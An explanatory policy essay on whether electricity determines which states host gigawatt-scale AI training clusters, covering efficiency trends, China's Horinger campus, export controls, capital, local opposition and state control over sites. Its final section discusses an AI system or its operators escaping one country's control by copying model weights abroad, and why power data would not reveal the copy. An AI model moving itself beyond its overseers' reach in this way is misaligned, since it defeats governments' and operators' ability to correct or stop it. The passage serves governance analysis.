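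## Whether electricity decides which states host advanced AI

A company that splits a training run among several sites still has to put each site in some country. IFP argued in 2024 that the choice of country matters a great deal, because the United States would probably have less oversight of powerful models if companies trained them abroad. It also expected a shortage of electricity to push them abroad. The full argument that electricity decides which countries host advanced AI, and so which governments control it, has five steps:

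1. The most advanced AI needs gigawatt-scale clusters.
2. Few places can power such clusters in time.
3. Small or scattered sites can't do the same job.
4. Electricity therefore selects the host states, the countries on whose territory the clusters stand.
5. A host state can govern what runs on its soil.

### How long an ability stays expensive

The power needed to train frontier models was doubling every year as of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Matching an existing model gets cheaper over the same period. S&P Global cites research which found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in pretraining, the first main stage of training, has halved roughly every eight months. That is a factor of about 2.8 a year. AI chips also do about 40 percent more work per unit of energy each year. For a run of fixed length, the two trends combine like this:

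power for the same ability after t years = starting power ÷ (2.8 × 1.4)^t

If a frontier run needs 1,000 MW today, the trends give:

| Years from now | Power to match today's model | Power for a new frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 1 | 250 MW | 2,000 MW |
| 2 | 64 MW | 4,000 MW |
| 3 | 16 MW | 8,000 MW |

The middle column is optimistic for most countries because it assumes access to the newest chips and the best methods. The later stages of training may also not follow the same trend. Still, reaching an ability first seems to take a gigawatt, and the power everyone else needs to reach it falls quickly.

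China's position fits this pattern. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China, but that its leading AI companies are only six to nine months ahead. If the computation used in frontier training runs grows fourfold and methods improve by a factor of 2.8 each year, a sevenfold disadvantage in computing equals a lag of nine to ten months. The comparison is rough because a country's total capacity is not the size of its largest training run, and Chinese companies have also learned from the outputs of American models.

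Running a finished model takes far less power than training one. A trillion-parameter model fits in the memory of a single server with eight of Nvidia's GB300-class chips. With its supporting equipment, that server needs about 19 kW, as much as 16 American homes use on average. The best open models that run on one consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several tests, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025).

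A government that wants one copy of an advanced model for its own analysts could run it in an ordinary office building. It needs gigawatts only if it wants its companies to train the next frontier model or to supply much of the world. Serving millions of people takes far more power than running one copy. The price of a given quality of output fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, but use grew so fast that companies kept building data centers.

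### Whether buyers can pay their way past the power shortage

CSIS called electricity the most binding constraint on American computing in 2025. Its main evidence was that the largest cloud companies couldn't get enough power for the chips they already owned, which made access to high-end chips a secondary concern.

IFP similarly concluded that most new AI capacity would have to go abroad if current trends continued. Forecasts suggested that AI data centers worldwide might need more than 130 GW of additional power by 2030, while American generation would grow by only 30 GW, much of it from wind and solar. IFP pointed to early signs such as a 5 GW campus that the American-owned company Scala had proposed in Brazil.

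In the December 2025 essay *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, Anson Ho and three colleagues argue that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues are pessimistic about the grid, but they agree that the biggest buyers can get around the shortage, because power is a small part of a cluster's total cost. They expect on-site generation to supply well over half of new American data centers from 2028.

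Buyers have also lowered their reliability standards. Meta designs many of its AI data centers without backup generators and to be available only 99 percent of the time, which allows 88 hours of interruptions a year. Backup generators cost about $1 million per megawatt, so leaving them out saves about $1 billion on a gigawatt site.

A developer that pays a premium for another customer's turbine gets power sooner, but the other customer gets it later, and the total supply of turbines doesn't change. The whole industry benefited when new suppliers entered the market. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that makers of engines and fuel cells expanded much more easily than many people had feared.

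So far the evidence suggests that the optimists are right that the United States can host gigawatt sites. Two years after IFP's warning, all five gigawatt data centers that Viseth counted in June 2026 were American. IFP's forecast applied only if power supply grew slowly, and IFP had recommended on-site generation, so it was partly right about how companies would respond. But very little on-site capacity is running yet compared with what companies have ordered, and the most demanding years of the forecast are still to come.

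CSIS's argument is stronger on speed. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, which models the returns on data centers in different countries, finds that the time it takes to get power matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. Returns are much worse in countries where projects wait a long time for permits and grid connections. This supports the idea that few places can power a cluster in time, but it also implies that officials and procedures cause much of the delay, so a country could improve its position without finding a new source of energy.

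### Small sites and the choice of country

Google and Microsoft already link distant sites, which weakens the claim that AI work needs a gigawatt in one place. Most AI computing has never been in giant sites. When Epoch AI launched its database in late 2025, the 13 large American data centers in it held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit of computing capacity based on Nvidia's H100 chip. That was about 15 percent of the 15 million that chip makers had delivered worldwide. The largest sites have grown a lot since then, so their share may be higher now.

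Splitting the work across several sites affects the choice of site more than the choice of country, because it doesn't reduce the number of power plants needed, and a small country may not have enough. It helps most in a large country with scattered pockets of spare capacity. The United States fits that description fairly well, which is one more reason to doubt that local shortages will push American companies overseas.

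### Where the computing is

The United States had 67 percent of the world's AI-oriented data center capacity in 2024. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's current share at about 11 percent, measured in gigawatts, based on Epoch AI's chip ownership data. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first covers data centers in the United States and the second covers chips owned by Chinese organizations. Both are consistent with Wang's estimate that the American total is about seven times China's.

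An Oxford University analysis cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) found that only 32 countries host the kind of data centers that advanced AI requires. Chen and colleagues project that North America, Europe and the Asia–Pacific will together have more than 90 percent of the leading companies' AI capacity.

The distribution could become a little wider. Europe 2031 expects countries outside the United States, China and Europe to have about 11 percent of AI computing by the end of the decade, based partly on these announcements:

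| Country | Gigawatt-scale projects announced | Total |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 GW | 5 GW |
| India | 3, 1 and 1 GW | 5 GW |
| South Korea | 3 and 1 GW | 4 GW |
| Canada | 2.4 and 1.2 GW | 3.6 GW |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.5, 1 and 1 GW | 3.5 GW |
| Brazil | 1.5 and 1 GW | 2.5 GW |

These projects add up to 23.6 GW, more than the 21 GW the same forecast gives Europe for 2031, though developers will probably cancel or shrink some of them. Canada, Brazil and the two Gulf states fit the theory that energy attracts clusters. South Korea imports nearly all its fuel, so it doesn't fit. It has a large technology industry and makes much of the world's memory for AI chips, which are more likely reasons for building there.

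Electricity better explains where data centers are built within the United States. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* states that power determines where companies build them. CSIS found that 29 American states were due to more than double their data center capacity as developers looked for faster grid connections. But it expected Northern Virginia to remain the country's most important cluster, despite the long waits there, because of its fiber networks and closeness to users.

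### China has the electricity

If electricity supply determined which states host advanced AI, China ought to be ahead. Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI hubs in 2025 and wrote that people there regarded energy as a "solved problem" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. In 2024 it added 429 GW of generating capacity, compared with 51 GW in the United States, according to Ma. Most of China's addition was solar and wind, so the gap in accredited capacity is smaller but still large.

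*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that this electricity boom could help China narrow the gap in AI. The boom has not yet produced a gigawatt-scale cluster. Huawei's campus at Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centers, is in Inner Mongolia, a region with plenty of coal and wind power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the campus has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

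Cottier and Bye worked this out mostly from satellite images. Four buildings had enough cooling equipment for 286 MW of IT power. Blurred, colored shapes over some of the cooling fans showed the blades were turning, and a plume of water vapor over one building suggested it was running too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's IT power at 170 MW, after allowing for partly empty racks and one building that had not yet opened. They inferred from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales that most of the chips were Ascend 910Cs, each with about three quarters of the performance of an H100.

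| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 1,246 MW |
| Computing capacity, H100-equivalents | 81,000 | about 1,130,000 |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | about 480 | about 910 |

Colossus 2 uses about seven times as much power as Horinger and gets almost twice as much computing from each megawatt. With its present chips, Horinger would need about 2,400 MW to match Colossus 2. China could probably supply that much power, but Horinger would also need about 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold only about 907,000 to all its customers by the end of March 2026.

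Horinger's estimated capacity has a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found just two other sites that might match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 351 MW in early 2028.

Abundant power did not make construction unusually fast either. Crews began clearing the land in October 2023, and 20 months later one building was running, with 42 MW. New Carlisle reached 398 MW in 16 months.

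### Chips

American export controls are the most likely reason China's sites are small. They limit China's purchases of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, calculate that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing capacity as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each chip is less powerful.

A change in the controls would be a good test of this explanation. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, concluded that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would get more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029. It could also build some of the largest AI data centers in the world. At 700 watts each, plus supporting equipment, the chips would need about 3.7 GW, which is less than 1 percent of the generating capacity China added in 2024.

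American and Chinese rules have held up sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Tom's Hardware reports that American regulators require Chinese customers to use their H200s only inside China, while Beijing has told Chinese companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations. A company that obeyed both rules would have almost nowhere to install the chips.

Access to chips doesn't fully explain which states host advanced AI. Norway and Sweden have not needed American licenses to buy chips, yet they have no gigawatt-scale clusters, in large part because of the grid. A country needs both chips and power, so looking only at China, which is short of chips, or only at Norway, which is short of power, can make it look as if the scarce input alone decides.

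### Capital, law and security

Building and equipping a data center costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, far more than most governments or companies can invest in one site. But investors seem willing to fund good projects in other countries. An August 2026 case study of Anthropic in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to frontier computing. Companies may have less money to spare than before, however. In June, Epoch AI projected that five of the biggest American technology companies would spend more on equipment and buildings in the third quarter than their operations brought in.

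Access to capital explains who owns the clusters better than it explains where they are built. Nearly all the companies that can commit tens of billions of dollars are American, and they have reasons besides electricity prices to build at home, where they know the courts, have staff nearby and need no export license.

Laws can keep chips out of a country, as in China and for a time in the Gulf, or keep a finished data center from switching on, as in Texas in August 2026. These legal obstacles can disappear in a day, unlike a shortage of power plants.

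Security might eventually matter more than either. IFP argued that foreign governments would try to steal the most powerful models, and that American intelligence agencies could protect sites at home better than sites abroad. The Iranian attacks on Gulf data centers also raised concerns about physical safety. Companies are still planning sites in the Gulf, but these risks give them a reason to keep their most valuable work in the United States.

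### Consent

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on local measures to restrict data centers. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 measures, and voters sided against the industry on nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). Opponents of data centers complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

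The measures differed in what they restricted, and a count of towns does not show how many megawatts they affected. A developer that loses a vote in one town can also try the next county. The results therefore probably affect where sites are built within the United States more than they affect the American share of the world's AI.

That would change if state legislatures or Congress followed the towns. A former congressman quoted in *14 Ways of Looking at AI* thinks the politics will get harder. He notes that Americans were reluctant to accept nearby nuclear plants even when the electricity was for their own homes, and that companies now want them to pay for a better grid to serve a technology that may take their jobs.

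Public consent to AI clusters depends partly on how they get their electricity. When a region runs short of power plants, electricity bills rise, and so does opposition to the customers who caused the shortage. Sites that generate their own power need less from the grid but bring turbines, noise and exhaust closer to people's homes. An energy-rich country can lose its advantage through such opposition, as Norway has begun to.

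### Territory, ownership and operation

How much control a country has over the AI in a gigawatt-scale cluster depends on who hosts the cluster, who owns its chips, and who runs models on them. These are often different parties. The Abilene cluster, for example, is in Texas, but Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI runs its models on them.

| | Who has it | What it allows | What it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
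| Territory | The host state | Inspecting, taxing, disconnecting or seizing the site | Recalling software that has already left |
| Ownership | The chip owner, under its home country's laws | Choosing who can rent the chips | Overriding the host's police or courts |
| Operation | The company that holds the model | Changing, copying or deleting the model | Running it without someone's chips and power |

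The host state has the most physical form of control. Nobody can move a gigawatt-scale cluster quickly or hide its substations or power plants, long rows of cooling equipment and hundreds of workers. If analysts using commercial images can spot turning fans in Inner Mongolia, a government with its own inspectors can find every large site on its territory. It can also stop a site by cutting the grid connection, or the gas supply if the site makes its own power.

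Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that hardware is a better target for regulation than data or algorithms because regulators can detect large clusters and measure their capacity, suppliers can refuse to sell chips to particular users, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Governments could therefore learn who is training large models, steer computing toward uses they favor, or enforce rules by withholding computing power.

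Satellite images and electricity meters can show that a cluster is running, but not whether it is training a new model, answering questions or testing drugs. Even the amount of computing can be uncertain, as in Epoch AI's range for Horinger, where the highest figure is about four times the lowest. To know what the chips are doing, a host needs access to the operator's records or to the machines.

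A host's bargaining power also grows once a cluster is built. Before construction, the company may be able to play several countries off against one another. Afterward it has billions of dollars in buildings it can't take away. Economists call this shift an obsolescing bargain, and mining companies have long experience of it. AI clusters differ from mines because about two thirds of the investment is in chips that lose most of their value within about five years. A government that seized a cluster would soon need new chips, and the countries that control the supply could refuse to sell them.

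The United States has influence over AI clusters it doesn't host. It licenses the chips for the Abu Dhabi campus, and American companies will operate much of it. In some respects the US government has more say over what runs there than the UAE does.

Chinese companies can train models on chips that China neither hosts nor owns. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that foreign cloud services will give Chinese users the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times Horinger's capacity. The countries that host the chips may know little about what they are used for.

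The US government is now trying to close that route. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that in November the government and American AI companies moved against chip smuggling, Chinese companies' rental of chips abroad, and the use of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones. If the rental restrictions work, they will depend much more on the nationality of the chip maker and the customer than on where the data center is. The 2.8 million forecast dates from October, so it may already be too high.

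### When the software leaves

A common worry is that an AI system, or the people who run it, could escape one country's control by moving to another jurisdiction. Although the cluster can't move, a trillion-parameter model can be copied to another country in minutes over a fast connection, and switching off the original site doesn't affect the copy.

The copy would still need to run on hardware with an owner and an electricity supply, so it would move from one government's territory to another's and remain under some jurisdiction. But the new host government might have weak laws, not know the model was there, or have its own reasons for wanting to keep it.

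How much electricity data helps a government find the copy depends on what the copy does next. One server draws 19 kW, which is too little to notice among the ordinary loads on any grid. A little over 50,000 such servers would draw a gigawatt, as might a training run for a more capable successor, and a load that large is much harder to conceal in one place. If the same work were spread over many rented data centers, it might not stand out on any single electricity meter. Cloud companies' records of who rents their chips would then be more useful than satellite images.

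A government that relies only on its power over the site therefore has to act before the model leaves. IFP pointed out that training a powerful model takes enormous investment, but a thief can run a stolen copy fairly cheaply. Good security at the data center matters more for preventing theft than control of the substation. After a copy has left, the original host can act on it only with help from the new host, the owner of the chips or the companies that supply them.

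The small number of hosts makes such cooperation easier. The United States and China together account for most AI computing, and a few American companies own much of the computing elsewhere. An agreement among them could cover nearly all the sites able to train a frontier model. But it would have to cover smaller sites every year, because training is becoming more efficient. If the efficiency trends continue, a run that takes a gigawatt now will take about 16 MW in three years, less than a single building at Horinger uses.
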